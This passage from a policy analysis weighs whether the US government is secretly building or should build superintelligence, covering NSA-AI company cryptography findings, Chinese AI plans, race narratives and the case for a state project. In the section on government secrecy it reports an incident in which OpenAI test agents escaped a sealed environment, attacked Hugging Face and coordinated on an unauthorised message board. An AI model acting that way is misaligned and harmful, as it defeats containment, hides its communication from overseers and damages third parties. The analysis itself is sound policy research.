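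The NSA aimed its detailed guidance mainly at classified and military networks and their contractors. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. The NSA had never approved these methods for national security systems, and it did not say that anyone had broken them. It also suggested RSA with a larger, 3,072-bit key as a stopgap. That would be strange advice if the NSA believed the companies had found a general way to defeat RSA, so the weaknesses are probably narrower or concern other methods.

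On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on OpenAI's website that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They were keeping their methods secret, had restricted access to the findings, and would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of plan. They also said the findings were unrelated to the papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had just published. Those papers concern the mathematics behind some of the *new* standards, and many people had assumed the papers had alarmed the NSA.

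This account has some support from two named people who have reputations to lose and don't work for the AI companies. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* repeats remarks made to the *Financial Times* by Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said that there had been a discovery and that it was new and valid. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

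The request to pause has weaker support. The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, that the request was some weeks old, and that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Three days later VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause. He added that Google had made similar but lesser progress, and that the companies thought they could plausibly crack encryption if they used enough compute. He neither names nor describes any sources, though he writes that he had spent the week in Washington and San Francisco.

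| Claim | Government statements | OpenAI and Anthropic's statement | Press reports from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use | Confirmed | Confirmed | Reported |
| There is no immediate general threat | Confirmed | Confirmed | Reported |
| The government and the companies discussed what to disclose | Not confirmed | Confirmed | Reported |
| The government asked for a pause | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | *New York Times* and VandeHei |
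| Google made similar progress | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | VandeHei |
| The government has held back unreleased models | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | VandeHei only |

The request probably happened. Two news organisations reported it, though they may have spoken to the same people. The NSA did not immediately answer AFP's questions about it, according to the news agency's story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This is a further hint, because companies have little reason to argue against slowing down unless somebody has suggested it.

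VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied with the request, and AFP took the joint statement as a sign that both were still running tests. But the request reportedly allowed a small team to continue under NSA supervision, so continued testing doesn't necessarily mean the companies ignored it.

The case resembles that of IBM and the DES cipher, when outsiders also could not tell whether the NSA already knew what a private company had found. VandeHei writes that the companies' progress "spooked" the agency. The agency may have been surprised, as the word suggests, or it may have known of a weakness for years, perhaps used it, and been alarmed to see two companies find it. One fear he reports among intelligence officials, that China could steal the companies' work, makes sense in either case.

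The kind of research that finds such weaknesses has changed since IBM's work. IBM's attack came from cipher specialists working on a cipher, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic found these weaknesses in their own tests of what their new models could do. Neither the companies nor the government credited the NSA's testing programme with the discovery.

### Holding models back

VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not say which models or companies were involved, or what legal power the government used.

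The claim is hard to interpret because the order disclaims any licensing regime, and so gives officials no approval to withhold. "Rejected" might mean that officials formally told a company no under some other power, or that they expressed concern and the company, which has government contracts and needs the government's goodwill, decided to wait. Outsiders can't tell whether a company delayed a model because of government pressure or because of its own tests.

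The administration has publicly intervened against a developer at least once. By 16 June 2026, two weeks after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, it was cracking down on Anthropic, which it justified as a way to avert an AI hacking crisis. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that dozens of prominent security specialists thought the crackdown might weaken American defences instead. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, complained of a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". The crackdown makes VandeHei's account more believable, since a government willing to pressure a company in public would probably do so in private, but it doesn't confirm that officials have blocked any particular model.

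If the claim is true, the government has gone beyond testing models and has some influence over when companies release them. The reported request about cryptography went further. It was a mild form of direction, since it concerned what researchers should study and who should do the work. But nothing public suggests that officials choose which models the companies train, how they train them or what they do with most of them, so the arrangement falls well short of a state project.

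### Two official programmes with grand names

The US government has also started two large initiatives that people could easily mistake for a state project.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order assigned the mission to the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, including the one at Los Alamos that designed the first atomic bomb. The department is to build a platform that connects the laboratories' supercomputers to the government's huge scientific datasets, and use it to train "scientific foundation models" and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The fields include fusion, biotechnology, new materials and semiconductors.

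A scientific foundation model is a large model trained on data from a field such as chemistry or plasma physics. It might predict how a new alloy will behave, but it is not intended for general tasks such as negotiating a contract or writing a legal brief. The order does not direct the department to build AGI, and it relies on cooperation with private companies. The Genesis Mission is therefore far more modest than the AGI programme the US-China commission called for in 2024.

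It could still make a later state project easier. The national laboratories have cleared staff, secure sites and long experience running supercomputers, which the NSA would struggle to assemble quickly for this purpose. If Washington decided to build AGI itself, the Department of Energy might be better placed than the NSA to run the project. This is an inference from what the laboratories already have, and no published plan gives the department this role.

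The other initiative is Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is supposed to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

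The force coordinates policy and is not a laboratory. Its report is due around 1 February 2027, if the 120 days run from the announcement on 4 October. Unusually, its leader is Clayton, the head of the intelligence agencies, who will now run broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. VandeHei thinks that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency, but he cites no official for this. Clayton has said that he sees a high risk in not being first, so the report may show whether he wants the government to build anything itself.

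### Is any agency training its own frontier model?

No official document or credible press report says that an American intelligence agency is training a frontier model. The agencies' known behaviour suggests that they are not. They want access to every company's models, they have a task force working out how to run those models on classified networks, and one of them reportedly kept using a supplier that its department was trying to ban. This evidence is not conclusive, because an agency with a secret model would also want to study competing models, and a sudden loss of interest in commercial AI would reveal the secret.

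The lack of public evidence should count more heavily against a large secret project than a small one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone sees a 10% chance that an agency is training a frontier model from scratch in its own data centre. Such a project would need a vast number of chips, a great deal of electricity and hundreds of scarce engineers, so suppose it would leave public traces 80% of the time. If no traces turn up, the probability should fall to about 2%. Now suppose the same person sees a 50% chance that an agency has secretly fine-tuned a company's model for codebreaking. That might take a small team and a few racks of chips, and leave traces only 5% of the time. Finding none should lower the probability only to about 49%.

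The public record is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge secret laboratory, but almost no evidence about whether agencies have smaller secret models. VandeHei says some of the best tools at the NSA's headquarters have long been highly classified, and there is no reason to think AI tools are an exception.

The hardest arrangement to rule out is a secret contract under which a company trains a model for the government in the company's own data centre. There is no evidence of such a contract. People usually doubt secret projects because they are too big to hide, but outsiders could see this one's chips, power lines and engineers and take them for ordinary business. The company's employees and the members of Congress who oversee the agencies would be the most likely to notice it.

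## Is the Chinese government racing to build superintelligence?

The case for an American race is much weaker if China is not racing and is not about to start. Chinese plans from 2025 and 2026 show that the government wants AI in every industry and in the armed forces, and is spending heavily to make its own chips. The plans contain very little about superintelligence. A state can put AI into factories and weapons without trying to build superintelligence, but people who argue that a race is under way often count all of this as one effort.

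### Spreading AI through the economy

"AI+" is the Chinese government's programme for getting AI into everyday use. Its main text, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), was issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, and calls for the adoption rate of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the goal as integrating AI into 90% of the economy, which is a much bigger claim. The policy covers crop breeding, elder care and bidding for public contracts, but as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

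China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, gives AI far more weight than the last one did. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes in the same collection that the state plans to fund the programme through government purchases of computing services and through bank lending, with some large banks aiming to increase their loans to innovative firms by around 30%.

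Cities then set their own targets. Chongqing's AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (Chongqing Municipal People's Government, 2026), aims for a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan (roughly $35 billion) by 2030 and repeats the 90% adoption target. Officials who have to meet those targets will push AI agents into offices and factories, and a superintelligence project would do little to help them.

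The national plan is competitive in tone. Chorzempa points to military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions" and finds striking similarities with the Trump administration's AI plan. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), however, finds Beijing's tone surprisingly subdued, given how well Chinese developers are doing. Both descriptions fit a government competing for markets and for independence from American suppliers.

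### Military use

Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the five-year plan gives priority to what the People's Liberation Army calls "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. Spending is hard to trace because China's published defence budget, which was 1.78 trillion yuan (about $250 billion) in 2025, has no separate figure for AI. Procurement notices provide a little more information; in October 2025 Reuters reported finding about a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI developer.

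Earlier that year, Triolo had written in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, that the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian and had little or no connection to the military. The tenders don't necessarily contradict him, because DeepSeek publishes its models and the army can download them without the company's help.

Military AI can be dangerous without being a step towards superintelligence. A drone that has to recognise a tank after losing its radio link needs a small, dependable model that runs on board, and building one is a different engineering problem from building superintelligence. American advocates have sometimes blurred the two. According to Transformer, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a defence contractor that sold military AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that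 the country quickest to integrate new technology into warfare wins. This is an argument for buying military AI faster.

### What Beijing has said about AGI

The best official evidence of a push for AGI is one clause in the five-year plan. In the English wording from Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), China will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), no consequential national policy document had mentioned AGI before, so the clause is a real change. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, notes that the clause takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document and suggests that the drafters may not have understood what they were writing about.

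Another explanation is that they meant something milder. Chorzempa notes that the plan repeatedly calls on the country to "accelerate" its work on AI, but only to "explore" AGI. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than superhuman ability. And people who use the term disagree about how to build it. Zhu Songchun, for example, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks that it needs a body that acts in the physical world. An American analyst might still list the institute he runs in Beijing as evidence of a race, because it has "General Artificial Intelligence" in its name.

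Leaders' speeches are consistent with the plans. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China had gaps to close in AI and should rely on itself and concentrate on applications. That July, Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan for global AI governance at the country's main AI conference. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and the researcher Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found that the leadership had not made AGI a national priority or target, and that most influential policy advisers did not think it was imminent. The new clause suggests that AGI has since received somewhat more attention.

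### Signs of a race

Some Chinese developers aim to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said so, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was certain and that the goal after it was superintelligence. These statements come from companies rather than the government, but American companies were saying similar things before the US government took much interest.

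The state's most ambitious effort is its chip programme. In 2024 it set up a semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), the third and largest of its kind. Reuters reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machine needed to make the most advanced chips. The sources compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and the sources thought 2030 was a realistic date for one. The AI+ policy also calls for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a company or state would use to train a frontier model.

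Beijing has also tightened its control over AI researchers and companies. The *Wall Street Journal*, again citing unnamed sources, reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the commission that called for an American Manhattan Project for AGI, describes official pressure on Chinese laboratories to use domestic hardware.

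A country that had lost access to the best foreign chips would do most of this whatever it thought about superintelligence. It would want its own chips for phones, banks and missiles, and it would try to stop its experts from leaving or giving away secrets. But these steps shorten the time China would need if its leaders later decided to race.

Some analysts think the United States and China are already racing. The historian Niall Ferguson describes a "barely controlled" AI race between the superpowers in a paper for the Hoover Institution (Ferguson (2026)). *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, finds a sense in both Beijing and Washington that technology competition is zero-sum. It adds that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like. These accounts describe the rivalry well, but a state can be an anxious rival for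 decades without trying to build superintelligence.

### Signs that there isn't one

The better evidence against a race is how the government uses compute, its scarcest resource. A state that wanted superintelligence soon would gather its best chips in one place, and Transformer found no concerted move to do so. In DigiChina's collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes a national network that routes work to data centres with spare capacity, along with rules to stop local officials from building useless ones. Only about 28% of Chinese computing runs in the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in America, so many chips sit in small installations that use them inefficiently. The network is meant to reduce this waste, but if the government learns to direct the country's computing, it could later use the network to concentrate chips.

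The state isn't taking over the companies either. Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, finds that the five-year plan gives leading firms more freedom to choose their technical methods and partners on state-funded projects. Most of the well-known Chinese models are also open-weight, so Americans can download them. A country seeking a decisive advantage would probably not give away its best models, though doing so may suit a country that is behind and wants customers. However, Chorzempa notes that nothing in the plan stops a company such as Alibaba from keeping its models closed.

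Funding is weaker evidence. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. This shows that Chinese developers are not matching American spending, but they might if they had the capital and could buy the chips.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were racing, "at any rate in public". They doubt that even Washington has raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The travel warnings and the Shenzhen laboratory are small steps towards the secrecy they found missing. Their conclusion still looks right on the public evidence, though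 that could change.

### How far behind China is

According to Caixin, Chinese developers had seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models in March 2026 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. By late September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led that index with 58 points, and the phone maker Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its newest model, slightly ahead of its Chinese competitors. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. These comparisons exclude any models that either side has not released.

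Part of China's progress may depend on American models. USCC reports accusations that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) have used large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation helps a follower stay close to the leader but is much less useful for overtaking it, because someone else has to build the stronger model first.

The gap in chips is wider. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated that Huawei's output in 2026 would supply about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Chinese sources also describe a shortage, though without such figures. China Electronics News (2026), a trade paper,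 wrote in August that the supply of computing power was still insufficient and that some of the country's technology was still catching up.

The shortage will probably ease, but nobody knows how quickly. Triolo expects domestic production to relieve the pressure and thinks the controls have sped up Chinese innovation. Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in 2025 that DeepSeek was not a threat but might become a closer competitor if it had as much compute as it wanted.

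China is close enough behind, at seven months, to matter even if it isn't racing. According to a commentary for the Lowy Institute, if American laboratories achieved superintelligence, Chinese ones could probably follow closely, much as the Soviet Union followed with the bomb. An American project might then gain a lead of only a few months.

### Where the race story came from

Transformer's article draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others about how American companies have used the idea of a race. American alarm began in 2017, when China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.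 In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Opponents of a California AI safety bill used the same argument in 2024.

Ideas play a larger role in Triolo's account. Researchers who worried about the misuse of AI had proposed limiting access to compute, since chips are easier to control than software. Around 2021 and 2022, the main target of this proposal changed from misuse in general to China. Biden administration officials combined the proposal with an interest in technological choke points and with philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which he had not developed with great-power rivalry in mind. This combination led to the export controls of October 2022.

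Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This is a good reason to discount American claims about China that come without evidence. But a claim can still be true when a company has a selfish reason for making it, so judging these claims requires evidence about what China is doing.

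### Two rivals that Washington misjudged

The United States began its first atomic bomb project because it feared that Germany would build one. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and after occupying Czechoslovakia it stopped selling uranium from the mines there. In late 1943 the US Army set up the Alsos mission to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 the mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb. The following April it reached the last German experimental reactor, in a cellar at Haigerloch, and found that the reactor had never sustained a chain reaction.

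A state project can outlast the reason for starting it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States tested its bomb two months after the German surrender. The fear of a German bomb was still reasonable in 1939, when the evidence for it was good and underestimating Germany could have been fatal. American analysts later underestimated the Soviet Union. They thought 1953 was the most probable year for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

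The "missile gap" was a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, more intercontinental missiles than the United States. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest figures. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs later led analysts to lower the estimate for September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was well ahead, but it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its own force during the 1960s and had more missiles than the United States by about 1970.

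The Soviet case resembles the Chinese one in some ways. Analysts had to guess what a secretive rival was doing, and people who stood to gain from high estimates guessed high. But the Soviet Union was building missiles, and the Americans were wrong only about the number, whereas it is unclear whether the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence at all. Satellite photographs can show how many data centres China has, as they once showed Soviet launchers, but not whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or recommending videos.

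### How an American project could change the answer

If most Chinese advisers doubt that AGI is near, a large American state project would be strong evidence that the people best placed to judge think otherwise. The American atomic bomb had a similar effect on the Soviet Union. Stalin's scientists had worked on a bomb on a small scale since 1943, and within two weeks of Hiroshima he put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. Rendall and colleagues warn that China, which is not racing now, may feel compelled to start if the narrative of a race becomes widely accepted.

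Triolo describes how the change might come about. The National Development and Reform Commission, which approves China's AI data centres, could decide that the contest had come down to one or two companies and give them first call on the country's chips. China would then have the concentrated compute that is missing today. The US Commerce Department might do the same for American firms, and each government would see its suspicions confirmed. (The formal logic of such mutual fear is a subject of its own.)

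American policy also affects arguments inside China. The US government published its 2025 AI plan a few days before the Shanghai conference at which Li spoke, and the plan's first line says the United States is in a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The official AI talks that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 may help these people, but a crash programme in either country would probably do more harm than the talks did good.

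None of this rules out a secret Chinese effort. Beijing does not announce its most sensitive programmes. In 2021, American researchers using commercial satellite images found about 120 missile silos under construction in the north-western desert near Yumen, which the government had never mentioned. The five-year plan contains almost nothing about superintelligence, but this is weak evidence that China is not racing, because a government racing in secret would publish much the same plan.

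Scarce chips are a better safeguard against a very large secret project. If the state took enough of them to train a frontier model, Alibaba and the other big developers would run short, and their releases would probably slow. But, as in the United States, outsiders could easily miss a small team or a project hidden inside a company. Such efforts would be even harder to spot in China, because the law requires organisations to cooperate with intelligence work and there is no free press to report them.

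## What is the case for a government project to be first?

The case for an American state project does not require China to be racing already. China might start later, or it might steal what American companies build. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence is probably only a few years away.
2. Whoever gets it first will have a decisive advantage.
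3. A hostile state would use that advantage to dominate everyone else.
4. Companies cannot keep superintelligence from foreign spies, and their executives do not answer to the public for how they use it.
5. The government must therefore lead the work and finish it first.

Aschenbrenner defends all of this in *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a prediction, since he thinks Washington will step in whatever anyone recommends, but he also calls a government project the only sane option. The US-China commission also called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. Cowan says in *The Soldier's Servant* that this was the commission's first recommendation that year, and that it came with a request for the DX rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, which moves a contract ahead of all of a supplier's other orders.

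*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the most practical detail. Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how such a project could succeed or fail. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, special forces operators and staff at the leading laboratories.

Others accept only part of the argument. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI, use it for military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. Clayton wants the United States to be first but has not said the government should build anything.

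### Near, but not too near

Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. In April 2025, Harris and Harris found that many people in Silicon Valley thought AI would be able to do most software engineering in less than a year. Their interviews with current and former laboratory staff convinced them that this belief was sincere. Coding agents have since taken on a good deal of that work, so the insiders had some basis for their confidence. Superintelligence is a much bigger step, and forecasts for it still differ by decades.

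A secure data centre with trustworthy chips and its own power supply takes years to build, so Harris and Harris want construction to start before anyone knows whether superintelligence is coming. The project itself would also take time, as the atomic bomb did. Einstein warned Roosevelt about atomic bombs in August 1939. The government formed a committee, gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his experiments, and did not launch a full-scale effort until December 1941. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and the first test came just under three years later, as *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) recounts.

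A project that began in January 2027 and kept to Groves's pace would finish in late 2029. By then, on Aschenbrenner's timetable, AI might have been improving itself for a year or more. To be first on that timetable, the government would have to take over the companies' researchers, chips and models, which is roughly what he proposes. But if superintelligence is fifteen years away, the government has time to regulate, buy what it needs and wait for better evidence. A new government laboratory makes sense only if superintelligence arrives sometime between those two dates.

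### What being first is worth

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could decide a war, and that the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Harris and Harris describe a decisive and "possibly permanent" advantage. Both claims depend on a long chain of assumptions, from automated research to the defeat of nuclear deterrents.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list several ways this sequence could fail. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Automated research might yield too little to sustain progress, or the next step might take more compute than the United States has. A rival might also sabotage the project or go to war before the project had produced any new weapons.

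Clayton's version is more modest. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) quotes him as saying that the risk of not being first is high because coming second would increase the dangers from adversaries, while coming first would make them easier to deal with. Someone can accept this without believing that any state could conquer the world. For example, if China's hacking systems were a year ahead of American defences, American power grids and banks would be vulnerable to attack.

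This makes Clayton's premise easier to believe, but it supports a much weaker conclusion. A government that feared a year's disadvantage in hacking would spend heavily on defence and buy the best models available, but it would have little reason to move several hundred researchers to a guarded site in the desert.

### What a hostile state would do

Harris and Harris say the race has already begun. They cite Chinese infrastructure plans worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for China's lower prices, which they think "could be viewed" as the start of a national push for superintelligence. The plans fit at least as well with Beijing's stated goals of spreading AI throughout the economy and becoming independent of American chips.

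Their better argument works even if China is not racing. National security professionals described to them a scenario in which an American laboratory gets close to superintelligence and China notices. Chinese spies steal what they need to reproduce the work, then sabotage the laboratory in ways that are hard to trace, and Chinese companies complete the system. If this is realistic, a country can stay out of the race until the last few months and still win it. However, China would need enough chips to complete and run the system, and its chip shortage is currently the main obstacle to this plan.

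Aschenbrenner assumes that an authoritarian power with a decisive advantage would dominate others, though nobody can test what the Chinese government would do with one. He also fears that Russia, North Korea, Iran or terrorists could use their own superintelligence to hold the world hostage. It is reasonable to want to avoid these risks, but a Chinese official who distrusts American intentions could use the same reasoning to conclude that China must be first.

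### Spies in the companies

Harris and Harris conclude that all the American frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that Chinese Communist Party spies have access to them. Insiders told them that foreign states regularly stole model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and the right hardware can run a copy of the model. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was the leading Chinese AI laboratory.

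Outsiders can't check most of this, because the sources are unnamed and the authors blacked out parts of the published text. The public cases they cite include a phishing campaign against OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese state-backed hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that gave them access to customers' data. These cases show that Chinese spies want such material and can get into large technology companies, but none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

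Supporters of a government project make one argument that doesn't rely on secret sources. American intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies face no such limit, so the Chinese government could know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does. The NSA's testing programme has presumably narrowed this gap since June 2026, but the programme depends on what companies choose to hand over.

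Companies also have a reason to underinvest in security. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company understood the danger and did not care, because tighter security would slow it down and the government would impose a light penalty at most. The researcher stressed that this was a guess about other people's motives. Still, a company that gains customers through speed bears the whole loss from a slower release but only part of the harm from a theft, which would affect the entire country.

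### The state's own record

Government secrecy has failed badly too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the plutonium bomb, and his colleague Theodore Hall independently did much the same. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American design. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor with broad access to the agency's networks, took a huge collection of classified files. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's hacking tools. Hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea built one of these tools into WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

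These thefts differed in how soon the stolen material could be used. Fuchs could pass on only knowledge, so the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plutonium plants, which took years. The NSA's tools were finished software, and WannaCry, which used one of them, spread about a month after that tool leaked. Model weights are more like the tools, because a thief who has enough chips can run them immediately.

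Governments have done much better with physical objects. Nobody is known to have stolen an assembled nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control is "surety" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Rebecca Gibbons, a scholar of nuclear nonproliferation, thinks surety would be far harder to achieve for advanced AI. One of her examples is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents escaped a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. A fence and armed guards would not have helped, because the breach began inside.

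Aschenbrenner would add extreme vetting, constant monitoring, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and rooms sealed against eavesdropping. These measures would probably stop many spies, but they would also exclude many researchers. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier laboratories are Chinese nationals, whom they consider a security risk because Beijing pressures people with family or money in China. The Manhattan Project accepted this kind of risk and relied heavily on refugees, some of them from enemy countries. Its German refugees included Fuchs, but also Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos.

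A state project would not automatically have more secure equipment either. American data centres contain many Chinese components, and factories in Taiwan make most of the best chips. Harris and Harris admit that a government project would have the same weaknesses unless it waited years for domestic suppliers. The project might also bring the work of several companies together in one place, where one well-placed spy could steal all of it.

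The comparison supports government help with security more clearly than government ownership. The US government can share intelligence about foreign hackers, vet staff and guard data centres while companies keep building the models. In November 2026, the Justice Department announced a task force to protect American AI against foreign agents and criminals. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its duties, such as coordinating prosecutions and advising on legislation, and none involves building AI. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), Attorney General Todd Blanche promised that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators".

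Aschenbrenner replies that protection strong enough to withstand China's full effort would be so intrusive that the company would end up as part of the state anyway. He may be right about a company whose staff can't travel freely and whose customers can't use its best product. But the government already has similar arrangements with Lockheed Martin, whose cleared employees build secret aircraft in guarded plants, and he names Lockheed and Boeing as possible models for his project.

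### Who answers for it?

Aschenbrenner also objects to companies being first because their chief executives would command the most powerful weapon in the world, though nobody chose them for that role. In his view, elected governments, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have proved themselves over centuries, whereas the special arrangements at AI companies failed when first tested. He is probably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within five days.

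Gibbons agrees that the executives lack a democratic mandate. A president who abuses power can at least face impeachment, removal under the 25th Amendment, or a military that refuses an unlawful order. But she proposes oversight and regulation of everyone who develops AI, rather than presidential control. She treats the American president's power to order a nuclear launch alone as a warning about giving one person so much power. Polls find most Americans uneasy about that arrangement, and some members of Congress want to require more than one person's consent for a first strike.

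Aschenbrenner's appeal to institutions has a deeper problem. He worries that an executive could stage a coup without employees' cooperation, because AI would by then be doing most of their jobs. The same would be true of a president. Officers who refuse illegal orders protect the public only while presidents need officers to carry those orders out. Harris and Harris see the danger and want safeguards like those in the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use the system unchecked. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials.

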